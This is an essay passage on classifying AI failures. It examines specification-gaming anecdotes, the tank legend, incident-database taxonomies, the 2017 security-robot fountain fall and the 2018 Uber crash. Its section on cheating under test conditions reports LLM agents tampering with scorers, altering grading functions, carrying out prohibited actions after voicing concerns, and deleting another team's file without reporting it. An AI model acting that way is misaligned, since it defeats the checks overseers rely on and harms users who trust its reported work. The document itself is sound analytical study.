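For example, suppose the reward is 1 point for each metre driven, minus 5 for each press of the bumper. Driving 100 metres forwards with four collisions scores 80. Driving 100 metres backwards with ten collisions scores 100, because there is no rear bumper to register them. The fault is in the reward, although it looks like a perception failure because adding a rear bumper would fix it. The reward penalises bumper presses when its designer wanted to prevent collisions, much as the imaginary office robot was rewarded for seeing no mess when its designers wanted a clean office.

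The story therefore fits the definition. The evidence is one tweet, which reached the spreadsheet through a Tumblr blog, and the entry lists no video. The story is plausible, and someone with an old robot and enough time could test it. But it concerns a network and a reward that a customer added at home, so it doesn't help explain why the Roomba in Little Rock spread dog mess.

The entry on a text generator has a much better source, a 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues on tuning a language model to human preferences. This kind of training maximises something like *r* − *βK*, where *r* is the reward for a piece of text, *K* measures how far the model's writing has drifted from ordinary language, and *β* sets the size of the penalty for drift. While reorganising the code, the researchers accidentally flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also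 flipped the sign of the penalty. In effect, the training maximised −*r* − *βK*, and the model learned to write fluent obscenities.

This case technically meets the definition of specification gaming because the objective in force ranked the worst text highest. But the model simply produced the bad text that the formula rewarded, without finding a loophole, and the fix is to correct a sign. Fixing the boat race is much harder because somebody has to think of a better reward. Describing both cases as "the AI gamed its objective" leaves out this difference, which matters most to whoever has to fix the problem.

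The entry on *Elite Dangerous*, a space-flight video game, should probably not be there. In 2016 the game's computer-controlled pilots began attacking players with extremely powerful weapons, and a headline announced that the AI had created super weapons and that "Skynet is Here", a reference to the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films. The entry quotes an explanation that blames "some form of networking issue", which let the pilots merge the statistics and abilities of different weapons. The pilots were firing the weapons they had, which the bug had made far too powerful. The entry mentions no learning and no score for the pilots to raise.

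The mushroom entry is harder to classify. Ellefsen and colleagues (2015) evolved neural networks to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, but presented the examples in alternating order. The networks learned the alternation and nothing about mushrooms. A rule that ignores the picture and switches its answer every time is always right on an alternating sequence, but right only about half the time on a shuffled one. Correcting the data would remove the problem without changing the objective, which was to give the right answer, so this is a data failure under the definitions used here. Krakovna's later definition also covers the training environment, so she can include the entry without contradiction.

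An incident can be both a data failure and specification gaming when one learned system supplies the reward for another. In one case, researchers trained a classifier on pictures of a finished task, then used its output as the reward for a robot arm that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The arm found an odd position that the classifier scored as certain success, even though the object was nowhere near the marker. The classifier's training pictures included no failures of this kind, which is a data failure, and the arm exploited that gap, which is specification gaming. Better training pictures would fix both problems, at least until the arm found another position that the classifier scored wrongly.

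### The tank detector

The most durable story of this kind predates the spreadsheet. Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* (2015) repeats a version in which the US Army wants a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train the network on half of each set, and it sorts the other half without a mistake. The Pentagon then tries it on new photographs, where it does no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

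Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, spent years looking for the original and collected more than 20 versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The versions differ in nearly every detail. The events take place in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the Gulf War. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood. They are in sunshine in the version that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart published in 1992, but under cloud in the version above. In the version told by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, the cause is two rolls of film developed differently, not the weather. A lecture at Rice University describes robot tanks that do nothing on bright days and start shooting when it is overcast, and one man remembered hearing the story told about pigeons in 1984.

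Hardly any version cites a source, and the few citations lead to other retellings. Kaufman noticed that the story came to be told with less doubt. The Dreyfus brothers' article introduces it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications", connectionism being the study of neural networks. Hubert Dreyfus's book of the same year repeats it almost word for word but drops "the legend of".

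In 1962 and 1963 Laveen Kanal and a colleague at the electronics company Philco-Ford built a real system to recognise tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which stopped the team from publishing the results. Neither the 1964 paper nor Kanal's recollection mentions a failure. The team's processing also removed absolute brightness from the photographs, so Branwen doubts that the system could have made the mistake in the legend.

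The most likely origin of the tank story is a remark from an audience member. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had used the story, to say that he was its source. About half a century earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, Fredkin had heard somebody present a network that could detect tanks in a picture. He stood up and said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network might have learned only to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

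Fredkin didn't say that anybody ever checked. Branwen suggests that the talk described Kanal's project, that listeners repeated the remark until the possible flaw became an actual one, and that nobody could contradict it because the reports were classified. Later tellers then had to invent how the Army found out, which would explain why the endings vary so much. Much of this is inference. Fredkin didn't name the speaker, he was recalling a conversation from 50 years before, and no search can prove that the Army never had such a network. Still, Fredkin is the only person Branwen quotes on the tanks who says he was there, and he recalls a question about a possible flaw, not the discovery of one.

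Even if the tank story happened as told, it would be a data failure. Every photograph had the correct label, and telling tanks from empty forest was exactly what the Army wanted. Training the same network towards the same objective, but with both tanks and empty forest photographed in all weathers, would have made brightness useless as a clue. Branwen also distinguishes unrepresentative data from a wrong reward.

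A true story has the same moral as the tank story. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist, ran a project to recognise 54 classes of insect from photographs. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held a single class. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in patterns that differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which shows which parts of a picture influence the answer, revealed that it was relying on the bubbles, not the insects. Dietterich reported both the mistake and the diagnostic himself, and concluded that one should always randomise the order.

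In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites and attacked its operator because the operator kept calling off strikes. Within days, after the story had spread worldwide, Hamilton said that he had misspoken, that the scenario was a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The scenario illustrates specification gaming well enough, but there was no actual failure to classify.

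### How a story picks up the label

Much of the distortion in these stories comes from retelling, and it can happen quickly. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues built a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. They made it flawed on purpose, to test whether people could spot the fault with the help of a tool that explains a classifier's answers. Branwen found an article from the following year that presented the fault as accidental and gave readers no reason to suspect it was deliberate.

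Writers also attribute human motives to machines. Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating*, a 2018 article about Krakovna's list, describes an agent in the arcade game Q*bert that "took to killing itself to boost its score". The agent had learned to lure an opponent off a cliff by going over first. This earned enough points for an extra life, so the agent could repeat the move forever. Its behaviour can be explained without a wish to die, as can that of the "suicidal" security robot of 2017. In the Q*bert case, the language only embellishes a real example of an agent exploiting its score. When writers use the same language about a machine that optimises nothing, they suggest a goal that didn't exist.

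Surprise is misleading in a similar way. A search that tries an enormous number of movements can find one that the game handles wrongly without any insight. Yet Kotaku called it "creative" when an agent slipped through the walls of a *Sonic the Hedgehog* level, and saw "occasional genius" in simulated robots that wiggled over barriers by exploiting a fault in the game. Surprising results can also occur without any search, as with the super weapons in *Elite Dangerous*, which astonished players too. If bugs surprise people about as often as hacks do, surprise doesn't help to tell them apart.

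People also infer the cause of a failure from its outcome. A system can score highly without learning anything useful because of a loophole in the objective, a quirk of the data or an error in the scoring code, and the anecdote sounds the same in each case. Branwen points out that even tellers of the tank story describe different faults. In some versions the network fails on photographs held back from the original batch, which suggests that it had memorised its training pictures. In others it fails only on photographs taken elsewhere, which suggests distribution shift. The difference is easy to miss because the story is equally funny either way.

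Defenders of Krakovna's list can reasonably reply that it exists to illustrate a mechanism. One reader commented under her post that concrete examples are a valuable shortcut when explaining safety problems, a "proof of concept" that something can go wrong. A single sound case is enough for that purpose, and the list has dozens. The boat that went round in circles is a valid example regardless of what happened in *Elite Dangerous*. Krakovna also published her sources, so readers can tell the strong entries from the weak ones.

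The reply fails when somebody uses the list for a different purpose. People submitted these stories because they were striking, and nobody counted the training runs in which nothing odd happened, so the list can't show how common gaming is. Nearly all the entries come from games, simulations and laboratories, so a consumer product failure that resembles one of them is poor evidence of a shared cause. Branwen thinks it's a bad idea to knowingly tell false stories to teach a true lesson, even in a classroom. Such stories give students no sense of how serious the problem is and researchers nothing to test their tools on.

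### Cheating under test conditions

Much better evidence now exists for AI agents built on language models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a reward-hacking benchmark covering 20 models, many of them on sale to the public. The benchmark measures the share of runs in which each agent cheated at an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. It counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

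One tweet about a backwards Roomba can't show whether other robots would do the same, while repeated runs give a rate and a margin of error. The margins here are wide. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its rank among models with similar scores means little. But the gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is far too large for chance to explain, and the tasks can't explain it either because every model faces the same ones.

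Tests can also rule out innocent explanations. An agent that edits the scoring code may have misunderstood what the user wanted, which would be closer to a perception failure. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that the models caught exploiting METR's scoring code could tell that users wouldn't want this, and disavowed such methods when asked. The UK's AI Security Institute saw something similar in hacking exercises. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway. This kind of questioning isn't possible with a Roomba or a story.

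A researcher can run a counterfactual test by changing one thing and repeating the task. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a check, inferring the answer from stray information in the files, or altering the functions that grade the work. Simple measures to close the shortcuts cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (87.7%), from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Lack of skill can't have been the main cause of the cheating, because the models completed just as many tasks with the shortcuts closed. Difficulty does play a part, though, since models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

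Controlled tests still depend on somebody deciding what counts as cheating. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files shared by several teams of programmers. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report. The agent broke a rule if its instructions told it to spare files in use, but otherwise this looks more like a side effect than cheating. Faisal doesn't give the instructions, and outsiders can't check them because Gray Swan keeps its test items private, a sensible precaution to stop developers from training on them. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

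Detecting hacks is also a problem. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that researchers usually rely on human inspection or on another language model as judge, and that both can be unreliable. He instead plants a loophole in each task so that a program can check whether the agent used it. Many published figures lack that safeguard. For example, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes an audit of 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a set of programming problems. The auditor, itself a model, concluded that in 63% of the successful runs Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

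Measured cheating rates also depend heavily on the choice of tasks. CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives Claude Opus 5.5 a rate of 11%, nearly three times Gray Swan's figure, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. CheatBench still ranks that model as the most honest of those tested. It gives xAI's Grok a rate of 78%, compared with Gray Swan's 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The two tests therefore rank models in roughly the same order but give different rates. Neither rate predicts how often an agent will cheat on a customer's own work, where the instructions are different and a simple line such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce the cheating.

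## The security robot in the fountain and how incident databases record causes

On 17 July 2017, a Knightscope K5 security robot, about five feet tall and nicknamed Steve, went down four steps at Washington Harbour, an office and retail complex in Washington, D.C., and landed in a fountain. Bilal Farooqui, who worked there, posted a photograph with the words "We were promised flying cars, instead we got suicidal robots." CBS News' *Security robot ends up in Washington, D.C., fountain* (2017) repeated the suicide joke and added that the K5 had apparently broken Asimov's Third Law of Robotics, the science-fiction rule that a robot must protect itself.

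Within the week, Engadget's *Drowned security robot wasn't a victim of foul play* (2017) relayed a report that nobody had pushed the robot and that it had shown no earlier signs of trouble. Staff had trained with it days before, and it was supposed to keep to a prescribed route away from hazards. Engadget inferred that the robot must have decided to leave the route, though the cause was still unknown.

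A week later, the manufacturer, Knightscope, said the robot had slid off its route. According to Keating (2017), in *The 'suicidal robot' that drowned in a fountain didn't kill itself*, the company retrieved data from the robot's "black box" and found that it had skidded on a "loose brick surface" while mapping the complex. An algorithm had failed to detect the uneven ground.

### Which label the evidence supports

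Knightscope's account best supports the label of perception failure, because it says the software treated the ground as firm, and driving over firm ground is reasonable. Robustness failure is almost as well supported. VICE's *Robo Cop Found Floating in Public Fountain* quotes the property manager's spokesperson describing a pilot programme in its first few weeks, so loose brick may have been new to the robot. Both labels could apply, since unfamiliar surfaces are a common cause of false readings. To choose between them, an investigator would need to know how K5s usually cope with loose brick and whether this one had any rule for slippery ground, because without such a rule a correct reading would not have kept it out of the water.

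Much less evidence points to a specification failure. That would require something like a route planner that scored routes by the ground they covered and ignored the steps, and nobody reported one. An assurance failure is possible, but it's hard to see how a supervisor could have stopped a skid in time.

All of this depends on Knightscope's summary of data that only it had, and loose bricks reflect less badly on the company than a faulty product would. The accounts also don't fit together well, because a robot that was still mapping the grounds may not yet have had a finished route to follow.

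Knightscope sent a replacement within 48 hours and gave the complex a month's credit. It called the accident "isolated" and said it would lead to improvements. Keating doesn't name any of them, so if later K5s didn't fall into water, readers can't tell whether the improvements were the reason.

### From news reports to codes

The fall is incident 68 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that opened in November 2020. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. People submit published reports, mostly news articles. Editors decide whether each one describes an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system, and they group reports of the same event under one number. Annotators then use the reports to fill in a set of standard fields, called a taxonomy. By 2024 the collection held more than 750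 incidents and 3,000 reports.

This process can't add technical facts that the reporters never had. Paeth and colleagues, who include several of the database's editors, say that details such as the system's configuration are often unavailable to them and sometimes lost for good. The K5's entry has about 30 reports, most of them jokes. The reports include Keating's article with the skid explanation and one about the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar, which was presumably added by mistake.

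McGregor (2021) explained in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*, at the launch of the first coding scheme, that the database can hold several schemes side by side because people will disagree. It therefore doesn't guarantee a single true account of each incident.

### A definition that covers almost any malfunction

CSET, the Georgetown policy group, wrote that first scheme to describe the harms, organisations and technologies involved in incidents. Only one of its more than 20 fields covers causes within the AI system, and its options are specification, robustness and assurance. Two annotators coded each incident independently, colleagues reviewed the results, and a random selection was checked again. The annotators selected all three causes for the K5.

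The K5 incident fits the definitions of specification, robustness and assurance failures. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, specification applies when a system's behaviour "did not align with the true intentions of its designer, operator, etc", and nobody at Knightscope intended the robot to go into the fountain. Robustness covers unsafe operation caused by features of the environment, and loose bricks are such a feature. Assurance covers a system that people could not adequately monitor or control, and nobody stopped the K5.

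Arnold and Toner, writing at the same centre in the same month, define a specification failure more narrowly. They require the system to be "trying to achieve something subtly different" from what its designer or operator intended. A lift that drops because its cable snaps meets the database's definition, since nobody intended the drop, but not Arnold and Toner's, since the lift was not pursuing a wrong aim. Almost any malfunction is behaviour that the makers did not intend, so the broad definition excludes very little. In the notation used earlier, it requires only an unwanted act with *U* < 0, while the narrow definition also requires that *R*, the score the makers specified, favour that act.

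The broad wording is practical because annotators working from newspapers can see what a machine did but rarely what its objective was. The annotators were also following CSET's usage, since its own one-line definition was similarly broad. The disadvantage is that people can no longer tell from the label what to repair.

Annotators coded about 100 incidents under this scheme. They marked specification in 45, robustness in 35 and assurance in 16, and found the cause unclear in 22. These figures add up to 118 because an incident could have several labels. Some of the 45 are presumably like the K5 incident, so the count doesn't show that wrong objectives cause nearly half of AI accidents.

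The counts also suggest that annotators didn't always apply the definition literally. If they had, every robustness incident would also have carried the specification label. The 45 incidents marked for specification and the 16 marked for assurance would then give at most 61 with a named cause. Adding the 22 unclear ones gives 83, so the field would have been blank for about 17 incidents. The scheme allows blanks, but it seems likelier that annotators sometimes used a narrower idea of specification.

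CSET built its second scheme around a formal definition of harm. The scheme separates tangible from intangible harm, for example, and actual harm from near misses. CSET applied it to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped annotating. Paeth and colleagues found that repeated work on the scheme's definitions and examples made annotators' answers more consistent but never uniform.

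### Known and potential causes

A third scheme deals with the shortage of technical facts by recording how sure the annotator is. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, presented it in 2023 under the name Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF). They demonstrate it on the case of a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. The site translated this into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. An annotator would work as follows:

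1. Identify what the system was for. The reports make this plain: translation.
2. Find earlier incidents with the same goal. One is Google Translate pairing "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy".
3. Use those cases, the reports and expert knowledge to infer how the system worked. One report says that Facebook had recently moved to neural machine translation, so the annotator selects "Neural Network" and "Distributional Learning", which here means learning from patterns in text.
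4. Search again for incidents involving similar methods, and infer the likely technical failures. In this case they are "Distributional Bias" and "Limited Training Data".

The annotator marks each label "known" if it is almost certainly right or "potential" if it is probably right. The annotator also attaches the supporting passage and can add a comment explaining the choice.

This is a sensible way to generate hypotheses, but the last step relies heavily on what tends to go wrong with translation systems in general. Nobody examined Facebook's training data for Arabic, and a programming error could have produced the same sentence. The method could also become circular. If early annotators blame limited data too readily, later ones will have plenty of similar incidents to use as precedents for the same answer.

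In the first 41 incidents, 48.68% of the labels were known and 51.32% potential. Each incident had an average of 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 failure causes, which implies about 304 labels, 148 of them known. Pittaras and McGregor say that goals are nearly always known. If all of the roughly 49 goal labels were known, then only about 99 (39%) of the 255 labels for methods and failure causes were. So the overall figure of 48.68% probably makes the causes look more certain than they were.

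Annotators have since covered many more incidents. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page gives these as the most common failure labels:

| Known failure | Incidents | Potential failure | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization Failure | 68 | Limited Dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe Exposure or Access | 47 | Distributional Bias | 25 |
| Lack of Transparency | 42 | Generalization Failure | 24 |
| Misinformation Generation Hazard | 36 | Incomplete Data Attribute Capture | 20 |
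| Distributional Bias (fourth, with 39) | 39 | Underfitting | 15 |

"Generalization Failure" is close to a robustness failure, and an outsider can often recognise one from the story. "Limited Dataset" is at the top of the potential column but missing from the known one, probably because reporters seldom see the training data. Some other labels are not really causes. "Misinformation Generation Hazard", for example, describes what a system might do but not why.

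For the K5, the GMF annotators recorded a known goal, "Autonomous Drones", and a potential technology, "Image Segmentation" (dividing a picture into regions). The supporting passage for both is a news item that begins "Don't read too much into this". They recorded no failure cause, which is easier to defend on the public evidence than ticking three boxes. Because the scheme displays its supporting text, readers can see how little evidence there was.

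### Broader classes, assigned by machine

A later scheme classifies the K5 incident under "Lack of capability or robustness", category 7.3 in a list of AI risks from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). This fits the skid explanation fairly well, but the category covers any system that fails to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions. It could include a perception failure, a data failure or a mechanical fault such as bad tyres.

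On the AI Incident Database's MIT page, 253 of the 261 incidents in the domain of "AI system safety, failures, and limitations" have this label. That leaves at most eight, out of nearly 1,000 classified incidents, for the domain's separate category of AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, including through reward hacking. Under CSET's first scheme, 45 out of about 100 incidents had a specification label. AI products can't have changed enough to explain that difference. The new category is much narrower, and the MIT list puts many harms from badly chosen objectives in other categories, such as misinformation or discrimination. Rates of specification failure taken from these databases therefore mostly reflect how the categories were worded.

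Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet assigned the MIT labels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that gives the model the raw reports of an incident and has it summarise the incident, choose the categories and write a short justification. The tool rates the severity of the harm in a second request. In spot checks, the severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents. Mylius advised readers to treat the trends as illustrative.

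Trends in incident data can mislead even when the labels are right. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Incident Timeline* reports that the share of incidents attributed to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Fraud and scams took a growing share over the same years, so the fall doesn't show that machines became more reliable. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that raw counts depend on how readily people report incidents, how widely they use the systems, and how often each use does harm. One entry can also represent many cases. The paper's search for chatbots that encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, matched 12 entries from 2025, which together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

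CSET has moved to broader classes. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorts incidents into six mechanisms. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but does damage where it is deployed. AI failures include errors, malfunctions, declining performance and bias, so the K5 would be in the same class as an Arkansas program that miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19% of the disabled people it assessed. The Arkansas errors, which involved conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, were discovered only after a lawsuit forced an inspection of the software.

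Hoffmann's scheme separates wrong objectives from other faults better than it first appears to. One of her examples of integration harm is Amazon's search engine, which ranked products promoting vaccine misinformation above accurate ones while doing its normal job of promoting popular and relevant goods. Arnold and Toner would probably call that a specification failure. The scheme doesn't separate perception, robustness and data failures from one another, but outsiders can rarely do that either.

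### What agreement between annotators can prove

One way to test a coding scheme is to have two people use it separately and compare their answers. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the two agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance would predict.

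Engineers who classify their own company's incident records tend to agree closely on causes. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers 156 breakdowns in services that run AI models, sorted into four root causes such as infrastructure failure and model configuration failure. When the engineers relabelled 31 of them, agreement (kappa) was 0.89. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports agreement of 0.930 on root causes, though this was the best result from several rounds of labelling.

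Detailed records are not always enough to establish a cause. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examines 20,574 real working sessions between programmers and AI agents. Human annotators gave the same cause in 65% of the cases they compared, and language models in 60%. Both rates were lower than those for the severity of the damage, the other difficult question. They are not corrected for chance, so they may overstate agreement. Explaining why an agent misread its user's wishes is harder than saying which part of a service broke, as the engineers had to do, and much closer to what an incident database needs.

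The one perfect agreement score comes from *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), in which the author and a second annotator classified 20 incidents from short descriptions and agreed on all of them, for a kappa of 1.00. But the second annotator, who had a disclosed connection to the author, marked four of the 20 as ambiguous. Disagreement on those four would have cut kappa to about 0.75. One of the four ambiguous incidents was a lighting-related error by a Waymo driverless car, and both annotators chose the same category because the description named a cause.

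Annotators who code an incident from the same report will tend to repeat its mistakes, even if they read carefully. If every newspaper had written, as Engadget did, that the K5 decided to leave its route, annotators could have agreed perfectly and still recorded the wrong cause.

The same caution applies to the best test so far of language models as annotators. MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two experts and eight models classified ten incidents. The experts were told to use only the raw reports. Their agreement with each other, measured by a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses, was 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the level of risk under the European Union's AI Act. Several models matched or beat the experts' agreement on severity, on the broad risk domain and on what the scheme calls cause. The cause field covers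 the stage at which the harm arose and whether anybody intended it, so it doesn't record whether a sensor or an objective was at fault. On the finer categories, which include "Lack of capability or robustness", the models that fell short did so by about one incident in ten, too little to matter in so small a sample.

Other projects have several models vote. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), two models labelled 252 incidents involving AI agents. They disagreed about at least one field in 134 of them, although they had the same instructions and the same text. A third model broke most of the ties, and an author settled the 22 answers on which all three differed. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) also used three models, to label 6,639 incidents. According to the study, its counts are less reliable for kinds of harm recorded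 mainly in news-style summaries. Its models could mark an incident as out of scope, which the study counted as a correct answer. Without a similar option, models labelling causes would have to choose one even when the report lacked the evidence for it.

### The case against a single root cause

Some accident researchers would say that the single cause the annotators are looking for doesn't exist. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that accidents almost always have several causes, including operators' mistakes, management decisions and design flaws. In her MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, she calls the search for one cause "root cause seduction". It gives investigators an illusion of control, and they then fix a symptom but not the process behind it, and the same accident happens again.

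MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Reasons for Accidents* gives an example from her work. Over seven years in the late nineteenth century, about 16,000 American railway workers died and 170,000 were disabled while coupling trains. Managers blamed worker error. Deaths fell only after the government outlawed coupling by hand.

Listing more causes may not satisfy the critics. *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025), a software practitioner's essay, acknowledges that Britain's official guide to root cause analysis allows for more than one cause, but rejects the method, arguing that complex systems fail through interactions between their parts. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) applies similar thinking to AI, drawing on normal accident theory, which holds that serious accidents are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems.

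The K5 incident fits Leveson's account of accidents because its causes extended beyond the software. The software missed the loose bricks, but there were also steps and water nearby, and somebody had chosen the site for a trial. Knightscope told reporters that it was "not commercially reasonable" to develop such machines in laboratory settings, which is a management decision about where mistakes will happen. *'Suicidal' Knightscope Robot Drowns*, from the security trade publication IPVM, blamed marketing claims that exceeded the robot's abilities. CSET's field allows more than one cause, but the three ticked for this incident all describe the AI system, and the field has no option for the steps or the marketing claims.

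Broader schemes also record causes outside the technology. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) allowed several causes for each of 202 privacy and ethics incidents. It found technical causes in only 12% of incidents and actions by people using the systems in 34%. Deepfakes are the most common type of incident in that sample, so these shares would be different for robots and cars.

The reply to Leveson is that separate causes still need separate fixes. Hoffmann argues this about her six mechanisms, noting that better testing can reduce AI failures but won't make a tired supervisor more alert. At Washington Harbour, a sensor for loose ground would have dealt with one factor, a barrier at the top of the steps with another, and a longer period under escort with a third. The counterfactual test can be applied to each factor, and several can pass, because the test doesn't require a single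 cause. Even the railway story supports this, since the managers had named the wrong cause and the government saved lives by removing a specific one.

Leveson's objection is a strong one against giving each incident a single label, but much weaker against the categories themselves. The MIT pilot required choosing one category from each list, and its researchers now suggest scoring how relevant every category is. That would suit the K5 incident better, since it would score high for lack of robustness and low for conflicting goals. The scores would still be based on 30 news items and a manufacturer's summary, whereas official investigators of serious car crashes can examine the vehicle's logs.

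## Two driverless car crashes reconstructed from logs: Uber 2018 and Cruise 2023

Knightscope told reporters what its robot's "black box" showed but did not publish the data. After two later crashes, in which driverless cars hit pedestrians, investigators used the cars' recordings to publish timelines accurate to a fraction of a second. The first car was a test vehicle for software that Uber, the ride-hailing company, was still developing, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The second belonged to Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary that had been charging the public for rides with nobody at the wheel since June 2022. That car was empty when it crashed.

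### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 p.m., Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo SUV running Uber's software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents but does not assign blame, obtained the car's data from Uber. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

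| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Herzberg classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, switching several times | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
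| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The car slowed slightly towards the end only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The "predicted path" column explains most of the crash. The software predicted where an object would go from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along that lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions. It then could not work out a speed, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. If the classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that Herzberg would travel along her lane, and neither prediction put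 her in front of the Volvo.

The pedestrian was moving across the road the whole time. She was about 10 feet from the median when the radar first detected her and, judging by the lane widths, roughly 30 feet farther across at impact, so she covered between 5 and 6 feet a second. Connecting her successive positions should have shown that she was crossing.

Classifying Herzberg correctly would have helped, but less than one might expect, because the software assigned the goal of crossing only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's movement, provided it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. The NTSB is not quite consistent on this point. In one passage it gives the missing crosswalk as a reason the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, while in others it treats classification and goals as separate steps.

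### Perception and prediction

Keeping to the speed limit is reasonable when nothing will be in the way, and for about four seconds the Uber car's software wrongly predicted that nothing would be. A heavier penalty for hitting people would not have changed the car's behaviour during those seconds, because the software did not predict a collision. The changing classification was therefore a perception failure. A data failure may have caused it, if the training examples included too few people pushing bicycles at night, but the NTSB's report does not describe the training examples.

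Discarding the previous positions was also a perception failure, although the sensors were not to blame. They detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the crash. The software was designed to discard an object's movement history whenever it reclassified the object, and a better camera would not have corrected that.

The lack of any provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk fits robustness best. The prediction software covered pedestrians at the places where they are supposed to cross and did badly elsewhere. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber had even trained the operators for jaywalking, on a closed course with motorised dummies, but the people who wrote the software had not prepared for it. The designers left out a fact about how pedestrians behave,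 which is separate from the value the system placed on not hitting them, although the omission could also be called a specification failure.

### The rules for braking

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had correctly placed Herzberg in the car's path and registered an emergency, although it still classified her as a bicycle. Two rules prevented the car from braking hard.

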